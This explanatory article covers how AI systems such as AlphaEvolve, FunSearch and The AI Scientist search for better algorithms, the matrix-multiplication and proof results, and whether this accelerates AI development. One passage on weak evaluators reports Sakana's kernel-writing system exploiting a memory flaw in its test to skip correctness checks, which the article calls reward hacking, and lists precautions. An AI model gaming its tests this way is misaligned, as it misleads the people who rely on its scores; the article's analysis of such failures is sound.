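# Automating algorithm research with frontier AI, and whether it speeds up AI development

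## What is algorithm research, and what is claimed about automating it?

Algorithm research is the search for better procedures for computing something, and for most of its history people did nearly all of it. Since about 2023, they have also used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In several fields these models have found procedures that beat the best human ones, and the companies that build them now use them to improve the methods for building the next models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. According to the report, some observers think the use of AI in AI research looks like the start of a self-improving feedback loop, while others see it as one more software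 tool, like the spreadsheet that replaced paper.

### Algorithms, in general and in AI

An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that turns an input into a result. A better algorithm can reach the same result in fewer steps. For example, someone looking up a word in a printed dictionary of 100,000 words could go through the entries in order, which might take 100,000 comparisons. Or they could open the book in the middle, see whether the word comes before or after that point, ignore the wrong half, and repeat, which takes at most 17 comparisons. The whole gain comes from the procedure, since the reader is no faster and the book is the same.

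In AI the word covers a lot of ground. A model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and every stage of making and using one involves procedures that somebody could improve:

- The architecture is the layout of the calculation that turns an input into an output.
- The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the error in predicting the next word.
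- The optimiser is the rule for changing the parameters to get there.
- Data selection covers the methods for choosing, cleaning and mixing the training material.
- Kernels are small programs that each perform one basic operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers).
- Inference methods govern how the finished model runs. A small model can draft an answer for a large one to check, for instance, which is often faster than having the large one write every word.

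Improvements are much easier to verify in some of these than in others. A new kernel should produce the same numbers as the old one in less time, so a test can be quick and use little compute. A new optimiser produces a different model, and someone has to train that model to learn whether it is better. Even then, a gain in a small model may vanish in a large one. This matters a great deal for automation because a system that searches for algorithms usually has to test many candidates.

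### How a company builds a model, and how research on it proceeds

Building a model starts with pre-training, the largest stage, in which the optimiser repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts general text well. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. One common step is instruction tuning, which a Belfer Center glossary defines as training on many examples of tasks and correct responses. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The model is then deployed, and every answer it gives users uses computing power.

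This division is a bit neater than the actual research. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Denain, Kwon and Ho considered sorting research tasks by stage of model development but instead sorted them by the steps of a research project, partly because a task like writing code for experiments occurs at every stage. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the proposal, lists the steps as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

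Suppose a team suspects that a different optimiser would make pre-training cheaper. It first has to decide whether to use scarce chips on this idea rather than on a dozen others. Then it designs the comparison, choosing how many models to train, their sizes, and what result would count as an improvement. Building the experiment mostly means writing code, and running it means keeping the job going across many chips and noticing when something goes wrong. The team then has to analyse the results to work out whether a 2% difference is real or luck. Finally, it communicates the result, and colleagues decide whether to risk using the new optimiser on the next big model.

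Epoch AI broke these steps into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction and a human combines them. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the list is useful because it shows which parts of the job a rising test score does and doesn't cover.

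Toner and colleagues divide the work more coarsely, into two jobs. Research engineers write the code, fix bugs and monitor the runs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with the engineering. The scientists' work depends more on research judgement, which people in the field often call research taste: the ability to choose problems, decide which results to trust and know when to stop.

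### Four achievements that are easy to confuse

AI systems can find algorithms. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model writes candidate programs, an evaluator (an automatic test) scores them, and the model uses the best ones as starting points for further attempts. FunSearch found a better rule for packing items into as few bins as possible, which is useful in warehouses and need not involve AI.

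AI systems can also find algorithms used to develop AI, such as kernels and training methods. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note that such discoveries already feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. A faster kernel makes the next model cheaper to train, even if people do the rest of the research as before.

AI R&D automation is a much wider category, covering AI systems that do AI research and development work people used to do. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates such work, including work on data collection and chip design. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which future models train. That was far more than the employee could have made alone, and making them required no new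 algorithm. Much of the work in this wider category now goes to agents, which are models that act over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reacting to the result. Each agent works inside a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow.

The companies openly want to automate more of the research. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and in September 2026 it said it had an "automated research intern" for menial tasks, as Cawley reported in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (2026).

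*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. This had not happened before, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so the result is better evidence that the system can cover every step of research than that it does the steps well.

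Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improved system helping to make the next improvement. It is full when the process needs no human, and *Technical primer*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reserves the term for that case. AI companies had not reached full recursive self-improvement when AISI described their work on 30 November 2026. Agents were writing and running code, fixing research infrastructure, doing experiments and, in some projects, testing their own ideas. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

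Wen (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a different survey with the same title, that repetition alone doesn't make improvement recursive. An agent could cut a kernel's running time by 10% ten times in a row without getting any better itself. For the improvement to be recursive, someone would have to use the savings to build a better agent, and that agent would have to find improvements that the old one would have missed or found later.

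Chen and colleagues use "bounded self-refinement" for a system that gets better against a fixed, external test. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, in their terms, would also change the test or the method of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey belong to the bounded kind. They acknowledge, however, that they can't see the leading companies' unpublished work, and those companies probably have the most advanced systems.

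The classic argument for a full loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

### The claim, link by link

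The present-day claim starts from less than Good's did. Nobody needs to assume a machine that surpasses people at everything, only systems that are good at one kind of work and a chain of consequences:

1. AI models can find better algorithms than the ones people already have.
2. The ability carries over to the algorithms that train and run AI models.
3. The gains speed up AI development as a whole.
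4. The faster development yields systems that are better at the same work, so that the cycle starts again from a higher level.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false, and each needs different evidence. Whether models find better algorithms is the easiest to check, since anyone can run the new algorithm against the old. It is harder to establish whether this carries over to AI's own algorithms, because many of those can be judged only after an expensive training run. Chen and colleagues see a related pattern in models that train on their own output. This training works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it can't. Tuning a known method against a score is also different from inventing a new one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) say the obvious gap in the evidence is on whole research projects, from start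 to finish.

Better algorithms don't necessarily speed up AI development as a whole. A company might halve the cost of a training run and still take as long to produce its next model, if the slow step lies elsewhere. Agents that write experiment code can also speed up development without discovering anything, so faster development doesn't show that a company's models are inventing better methods.

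Wen finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The studies in Wen's survey don't yet establish that improvement reliably accelerates. Even a real speed-up could fade if each further improvement is harder to find than the last. The balance between faster research and rising difficulty can be studied mathematically.

### Amdahl's law

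The standard tool for reasoning about whole-process speed-ups comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl, a designer of mainframe computers, made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, but the arithmetic applies to any process with several parts. If a share *p* of the total time goes to work that becomes *s* times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

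The denominator is the new total time as a share of the old. The part that isn't sped up still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part shrinks from *p* to *p*/*s*.

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, and agents make the coding ten times faster. The coding then takes two hours instead of 20, but the other work still takes 20, so the week's work takes 22 hours and is done about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the work would be done only twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up overall, AI would have to take over the work that fills nine-tenths of the original hours and finish it instantly.

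*p* is a share of time, but it is easy to use a share of output by mistake. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic, the company behind Claude, as saying that Claude was writing over 80% of its merged code as of May 2026. That is a share of output, so it isn't enough to estimate how much faster AI development has become. If writing code took a third of a project's time, doing all of it instantly would make the project 1.5 times faster. Chen and colleagues add that choosing research directions remained a bottleneck at Anthropic.

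The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but people disagree about whether *p* stays fixed. The formula helps in comparing the scenarios that Toner and colleagues collected at the workshop. In the explosive scenario, *p* climbs towards 1 as AI overcomes each remaining bottleneck in turn, and a boost of perhaps 20% over human-only research grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In what they call the Amdahl's law model, AI remains unable to do some activities, such as coming up with whole new research programmes or operating data centres, and these hold progress to a manageable pace. In another scenario, research keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, and these appear as fast as AI automates the old ones. Progress might still be very rapid, with people at the centre of it. In a "fizzle", AI takes over more and more of the research, but capabilities plateau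 anyway because the research yields too little for the computing power and other inputs it uses.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will distinguish between these scenarios in advance. Their example is models' trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software tools and predict that performance will catch up once they improve. A lack of visible bottlenecks is just as ambiguous, since there may be none or AI may not have reached them yet.

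## How does a language model find a better algorithm?

Those scenarios all require models to beat the algorithms people already have. In 2023, a model simply asked for a faster way to multiply matrices would usually have returned the textbook method or proposed a new one that didn't work. The systems that did better, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, put the model in a loop with an evaluator. The evaluator might time a program, count bins or check a proof, and the results depend a lot on which of these checks a problem allows.

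### Evolving a program

In FunSearch's bin-packing problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin immediately. A well-known rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who built FunSearch, wrote the packing program themselves, except for one short function that they left to the language model. That function takes an item and a bin and returns a score for how well they match. The evaluator then packed test items with each version of the function and counted the bins used.

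The resulting rules put an item into a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight. Otherwise they place it in a bin that will still have plenty of room, which avoids leaving many small gaps that no later item can fill. A person can see this by reading the code, and the same code works on items that weren't in the test.

AlphaEvolve uses the same basic loop:

```
population = [seed program]              # a person writes this
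score the seed with the evaluator        # a person writes this too

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = pick some good, varied programs from the population
    prompt  = problem description + parents + their scores
    change  = language_model(prompt)
    child   = a parent with the change applied
    if child runs and passes the correctness checks:
        add child to the population, with its score
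    remove weak programs

return the best program found
```

If the system always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, the population would soon consist of near-copies of one program, and the search would stall if that program's approach couldn't be improved further. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two remedies. The first is to keep several populations, called islands, that evolve separately. The second, MAP-Elites, keeps good programs that differ in traits such as length or complexity, so that a short program can survive alongside a longer, faster one.

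People used genetic programming to evolve programs long before language models existed. It changes programs at random, and most random changes break them. Suppose an improvement needs a new 30-character expression, say one that makes the search take smaller steps as it goes on. There are about 10^59 strings of 30 printable characters, and almost none of them is valid code. A language model trained on huge amounts of code will often write something sensible at the first attempt. It can also change several distant lines so that they still fit together, borrow a technique from a different field, and use the scores in the prompt to make a better guess.

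Building on earlier programs also matters. When Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, switched off parts of the system, results got worse if the model kept starting from the seed program instead of its descendants. Results also got worse if they used only a small model. Better models have also reduced the number of samples the search needs. FunSearch worked on a function of perhaps 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples, which makes it practical to spend much longer testing each one.

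People still have to set up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, found that writing down the goal was a large part of the job. A user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program (usually a naive one) and a way to score the results. The experts discovered many of the requirements only after experiments were running, and they spent months finding the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions.

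Several open-source versions of the loop exist. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests Google's advantage doesn't come mainly from the loop, though benchmarks with a known target are an easier test than an open problem.

Evolutionary search needs a score that is automatic, takes few resources to compute, and is fine-grained enough that a slightly better program scores slightly higher. It tends to stall when an improvement requires several changes that don't help individually, because selection discards the intermediate versions.

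### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is easier to appreciate with the numbers written out. To multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B the ordinary way, each of the four entries of the answer takes two multiplications. The top left entry, for instance, is a11·b11 + a12·b21. That makes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write as follows:

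```
p1 = a11 (b12 - b22)            c11 = p5 + p4 - p2 + p6
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22            c12 = p2 + p1
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11            c21 = p6 + p3
p4 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)     c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 - p3
p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p6 = a22 (b21 - b11)
p7 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
```

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are −2, 24, 35, −30, 65, 8 and 22. The top left entry of the answer is 65 − 30 − 24 + 8 = 19. The ordinary method gives the same result, 1·5 + 2·7 = 19. The other three entries are 22, 43 and 50, which are also correct.

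Strassen's method isn't worth using for a single pair of 2×2 matrices, because it needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method needs four. It helps with large matrices. You can cut each large matrix into quarters and treat the quarters as the entries a11, a12 and so on. Every multiplication in the list then multiplies two smaller matrices, which takes much more computation than adding them. You can use the same method again for each of the seven smaller products. This works only because the method never swaps an *a* and a *b*, since the order in which matrices are multiplied changes the answer.

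If a scheme multiplies *k*×*k* matrices with *r* multiplications, applying it recursively to *n*×*n* matrices takes on the order of *n* to the power log_k(*r*) multiplications. This is because each time *n* grows by a factor of *k*, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of *r*. For 2×2 matrices, eight multiplications give an exponent of log₂ 8 = 3, and seven give log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

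| Scheme | Size | Multiplications | Exponent | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 2×2 | 8 | 3 | any numbers |
| Strassen (1969) | 2×2 | 7 | 2.807 | any numbers |
| Ordinary method | 4×4 | 64 | 3 | any numbers |
| Strassen applied twice | 4×4 | 49 | 2.807 | any numbers |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 4×4 | 47 | 2.777 | only arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 4×4 | 48 | 2.7925 | complex numbers |
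| Dumas and colleagues (2025) | 4×4 | 48 | 2.7925 | ordinary fractions too |

AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, used reinforcement learning rather than a language model. Its method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications works in single-bit arithmetic but not for ordinary numbers, so the record for those remained 49.

Saving one multiplication in 49 makes a bigger difference for larger matrices, because the 4×4 scheme is applied recursively. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes six levels of recursion, since 4,096 is 4⁶. The ordinary method needs 64⁶ multiplications, or about 68.7 billion. Strassen's needs 49⁶, or 13.8 billion, and AlphaEvolve's needs 48⁶, or 12.2 billion, which is 12% fewer than Strassen's.

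The model improved a search program, which then found the 48 products. Novikov and colleagues started from a standard program that looks for such schemes by repeatedly adjusting the coefficients to reduce an error. AlphaEvolve changed, for instance, how the program chose its starting values and how it adjusted them. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached. Anyone can check the final scheme by expanding the products and collecting terms, so in this case the evaluator had very little room for error.

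Later work made the result more usable without reducing the number of multiplications. AlphaEvolve's scheme uses the square root of −1 even when the matrices contain only ordinary numbers. Dumas and colleagues transformed it into an equivalent scheme that uses only fractions. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one, which takes 63 multiplications, down from the previous record of 66. They also note that someone had announced a similar 48-multiplication result before AlphaEvolve. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (March 2026) presents a scheme that reduces rounding errors but still uses 48 multiplications.

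None of this makes a computer noticeably faster. With additions counted, the fraction-only scheme takes about 10.8·*n*^2.7925 operations, against about 7·*n*^2.807 for Strassen's original. If the recursion runs down to single numbers, the new scheme takes fewer operations only when *n* exceeds roughly six trillion. Variants of the two methods lower the constants to 7 and 5, but the new scheme still needs *n* in the billions to come out ahead, far beyond any real matrix. The 56-year-old record that AlphaEvolve broke was for the number of multiplications, which matters to mathematicians but mostly not to engineers. AlphaEvolve's savings inside Google came from other targets, such as scheduling in data centres.

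The 48-multiplication algorithm didn't set a record for the exponent either. Theorists had long ago proved bounds well below 2.79 by combining identities in more elaborate ways. The best bound before the autumn of 2026 was 2.371177, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026).

### When the evaluator is a proof checker

The exponent of matrix multiplication, usually written ω, is the smallest power of the matrix dimension that any method's operation count can approach as the matrices grow without limit. Bounds on ω have to be proved, because no finite set of timings or other tests can establish them.

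Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs by computer. Somebody writes the theorem in a formal language, the model writes a proof in the same language, and a small trusted program checks every step. If a step fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again. A confident tone doesn't affect the checker, and it is as reliable at the end of a long proof as at the start. But it rejects a proof that is missing one lemma just as it rejects one that is nowhere near correct, so a long proof has to be broken into pieces that the checker can accept separately. The search can also get stuck because nobody has yet written the necessary definitions in the formal language.

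In OpenAI's published work, the checker mostly came in at the end. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments for one batch of problems, people turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. The model did part of the trying, checking and revising in its own reasoning, and Lean checked the finished arguments.

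Most attempts failed. *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI put about 4,000 research problems to its model, and that by late November OpenAI's public collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 series. If each series deals with one problem, the collection covers a little under one in ten of the problems. Each selected result took about three hours of computing on average, and about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. It matters which results have one. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error, and that none of the three had been checked in Lean.

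Matrix multiplication was one of the successes. OpenAI's collection lowered the bound on ω to below 2.258 in late September, and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. The model proved that algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 2.25 must exist, but it didn't produce one. This is an example of "existence instead of construction", which *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists as a recurring pattern in its examination of 38 of the problem families in OpenAI's October release.

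People then produced an explicit algorithm within weeks. Shpilka (2026) gave one version on 27 October, in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass gave another three days later. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) explain the proof in a form that holds in every number system where division works.

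Pass's version starts from a trick for multiplying polynomials, and the first step is simple enough to follow. Suppose a polynomial A has to be multiplied by each of *P*₁, *P*₂, and so on up to *P*_(c+1). Done directly, that takes *c* + 1 multiplications. Instead, multiply A by each of the *c* differences *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and so on. Shift the results by one place each and add them up, and everything in the middle cancels:

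A·*P*₁ − *z*^c·A·*P*_(c+1)

If *c* is large enough, the two remaining terms don't overlap, so A·*P*₁ can be read off directly. The other products then follow one after another from the differences, so *c* multiplications give *c* + 1 products. But each difference is slightly longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the gain. OpenAI's proof contained a way round this for a small case, and Pass generalised it. There is a stretch of zeros between the two remaining terms, and part of one more product fits into it. With this change, *c* multiplications yield *c* + 2 results, which does reduce the total work.

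Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the saving, and a further construction turns it into a way of multiplying matrices. The exponent can then get as close as one likes to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, which is already below the old record. With *c* = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows.

On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that 9/4 is also the lower limit, so ω is exactly 2.25. Many researchers had expected 2, which would have meant that multiplying matrices takes hardly more work than writing down the answer. The manuscript also gives a lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, for every matrix size *n*. For 4×4 matrices the bound is only 12, so there may well be a method that needs fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's 48.

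The new algorithms are even less practical than the 48. Pass calls the construction "galactic", the usual term for a method whose hidden constants are so large that it beats other methods only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

In an even more extreme example, OpenAI announced on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that the worst-case time is exponential. OpenAI's model found an algorithm that does fundamentally better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a refutation by Anthropic's Claude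 alongside OpenAI's.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that the better of its two versions tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. On any input that a computer could store, then, the algorithm is the brute-force search it is supposed to replace. Szeider also confirmed that the statement checked in Lean correctly expresses the intended result, though for a somewhat weaker bound.

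The proofs are remarkable, and solving such problems is probably good evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't settle whether AI can speed up its own development. A proof checker verifies that a theorem is true, and a theorem about infinitely large inputs can be true without saving any computing time in practice, so someone who wants a faster program still has to run it and time it.

### Agents that branch

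Much of AI research fits neither pattern. A team that wants to know why a model gets worse after a certain stage of training has no theorem to prove and often no single number to improve. Agents suit this kind of work, but an agent that follows only one approach can waste days on a bad early decision, so many systems let it pursue several.

The system organises its attempts as a tree. Each node stores the project's code, results and notes at that point. From any node the agent can try several continuations, and if they fail, the system goes back to an earlier node. Trying every path would take too long. With five options at each of six steps there are 15,625 paths, and at an hour per path it would take almost two years to run them one at a time.

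So the system needs a rule for choosing which node to extend. A standard one adds a bonus for neglected nodes:

priority = score so far + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the total number of attempts, *n* is the number made from this node, and *c* sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose one node has a score of 0.80 after 20 attempts and another has 0.75 after only two. With *c* at 0.1, the first gets a priority of about 0.84 and the second about 0.87. The system tries the second, even though its score is lower, because two attempts give little evidence of how good it could be.

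The second version of The AI Scientist works in a similar way. Its agent starts several attempts in parallel, marks the ones that crash and tries to repair them. It moves in stages from a first working experiment to tuning, then the main experiments, and finally ablations, which remove one component at a time to see which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best attempt to carry forward, which is a much less objective way to evaluate results than using a proof checker or even counting bins.

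Branching and evolution become hard to tell apart when results can be scored reliably. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with tree search on scientific tasks with measurable results. The system produced 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-written methods on a public leaderboard.

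The main drawback of a research tree compared with evolutionary search is that each node may involve an hour of training on expensive chips, whereas an evolutionary system can discard thousands of small programs at little expense. The main advantage is that the agent can continue a line of work through several steps that show no gain yet. Without an evaluator that can recognise promising nodes, though, the tree mostly adds expense.

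### Who chose the problems?

In the cases so far, people picked the problems. Google DeepMind's researchers chose bin packing and 4×4 matrix multiplication and wrote the evaluators for both. OpenAI's staff gave their model the open questions, including the one about ω, which had been a famous problem since Strassen. The model could formalise its own proof, but people wrote Lean's proof checker.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions that Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate two classic problems, including the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Checking each candidate was very slow, so they had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checking program as well, which sometimes made it 10,000 times faster. They then confirmed the final results with the original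 program. This is one of the few cases in which an AI system improved its own evaluator and people kept a trusted copy to compare it with.

In the work on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, a programmer again supplied the instructions, starting code and evaluator. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found a weakness that concerns factoring legacy 1024-bit RSA encryption keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026).

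The problems above were unusually well chosen. Each was important enough to be worth solving, hard enough that people hadn't already finished it, and precise enough for a machine to evaluate an answer. Finding problems like that takes research judgement, and the published results provide little evidence of how well models do it.

### What a weak evaluator does to the search

A search finds whatever scores well, so any gap between the score and the real goal gets worse the longer the search runs. Suppose one candidate in a million is a real improvement, while one in ten thousand gets a top score through a bug in the test. A million candidates will contain about one real improvement and a hundred fakes. An evolutionary system also builds new candidates from the fakes, so the population soon consists mostly of refined ways to exploit the bug.

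Random noise can also make a candidate look better than it is. If a thousand candidates are all exactly as good as the old algorithm, and each measurement has a random error of about 1%, the highest scorer will look roughly 3% better. Repeating the test on the winner with fresh data catches this mistake, but it doesn't catch a bug.

Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind The AI Scientist, ran into the other problem in February 2025, when it released the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used an evolutionary loop to write faster kernels, and Sakana said that it sped up some operations by as much as 100 times. Users who ran the code soon found that one of the supposedly fast kernels was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases let a kernel skip the correctness check.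 Raising a score by exploiting the test is called reward hacking. The system did this without being told to cheat, because the search selected for speed and a kernel that avoids the real work is very fast.

The case is more worrying because kernels are supposed to be among the easiest things to verify. Ideally, the check would just compare the new kernel's output with the old one's. In practice, it is a program running on the same machine as the candidate kernel, and the search can exploit that program's mistakes too. Sensible precautions include running the test where the candidate can't access the test's memory, changing the inputs every time, and treating any result that seems too good as a probable bug.

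Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by trustworthiness, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and find that more trustworthy evaluators go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. They also cite work showing that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. Most new systems in their survey therefore rely on external feedback, such as the results of running the code.

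Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that there is a limit to what a search with a fixed evaluator can discover. They distinguish two difficulties. In some fields the standard of success is clear but slow to apply, as with a drug that needs years of trials. A new concept is harder to evaluate, because its value may lie in questions that nobody can yet ask. No existing test would have given "entropy" a high score when it was new, since much of its usefulness came from theories that people built on it afterwards. According to Cao and Yang, current systems search and recombine within a vocabulary that people have given them.

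They wrote that in July 2026, and the autumn's proofs make it look a bit too strong. The proof that ω is exactly 9/4 assigns tensors (grids of numbers with more than two dimensions) a kind of "price" and builds special "sphere tensors". Xie judged several devices in the October release to be new, but found no foundational theory on the scale of the great ones in modern mathematics. Still, each of these inventions helped prove a theorem that people had already asked about, so the system could test them against a fixed target. New ways of training a model rarely come with such a firm test.

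## What changes when these systems are pointed at AI research?

A company that wanted to redirect this capacity to AI research would need a list of problems, a test for each one and a lot of computing power. OpenAI's largest mathematical effort gives a sense of how much. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, meaning that its speed would grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that it can. They used about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which is enough for 130 million chatbot answers of 1,000 tokens each. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

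AI research would need computing power for experiments as well as for the agents' own reasoning. Agents looking for a proof mostly need to think, and formalising and checking the Navier–Stokes argument in Lean took only another 17 hours. To find a better optimiser, they would also have to train models to test their ideas, on chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the company's next model.

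### Writing the problem down

"Make our models better" is too vague a goal for a search to optimize. A usable goal might be to find a training procedure that reaches a fixed error on held-out text (text the model didn't see in training) in the fewest chip-hours, with the same architecture and data every time. Somebody then has to write an evaluator that also enforces the less obvious conditions. The new procedure mustn't train on the held-out text, make the finished model slower to run, or fail whenever a chip stops working. If the evaluator misses one of these, the search may well exploit the gap, as happened with Sakana AI's kernels.

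Mathematicians had done much of the work of choosing important questions and stating them exactly before the models arrived. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize problems, had published four exact versions of the Navier–Stokes question. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the two versions in which flows stay smooth, and gave other groups the two in which flows can break down. AI research has no comparable public stock of exact questions that everyone agrees are important.

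OpenAI's staff also decided which problems the agents worked on and which ideas they shared. They started agents on all the open Millennium problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to answer a question similar to the Navier–Stokes problem, but about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that answer. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, and the group that found the proof had received such hints. In AI research, people or a model would have to make similar decisions with less certainty about which intermediate results were correct.

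### From theorems to training methods

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI will change AI research as it has changed mathematics, and partly for that reason he expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel attributes AI's ability to solve mathematical problems to its great persistence and its superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

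The persistence comes from running many agents at once. Patel (2026), in the interview *Noam Brown*, estimates that one person would need about 4,000 years of full-time thinking to get through 130 billion tokens. Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, replied that a team of agents uses tokens less efficiently than a single agent, which has the whole context, and that there is little good science on how large the loss is at this scale.

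Patel thinks AI research rewards this kind of work more than mathematics does. Mathematicians often care about a conjecture because trying to prove it may lead to new theory. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." An AI company mostly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it can use one without knowing why it works. Working through a long list of unglamorous ideas might therefore suit an AI laboratory very well.

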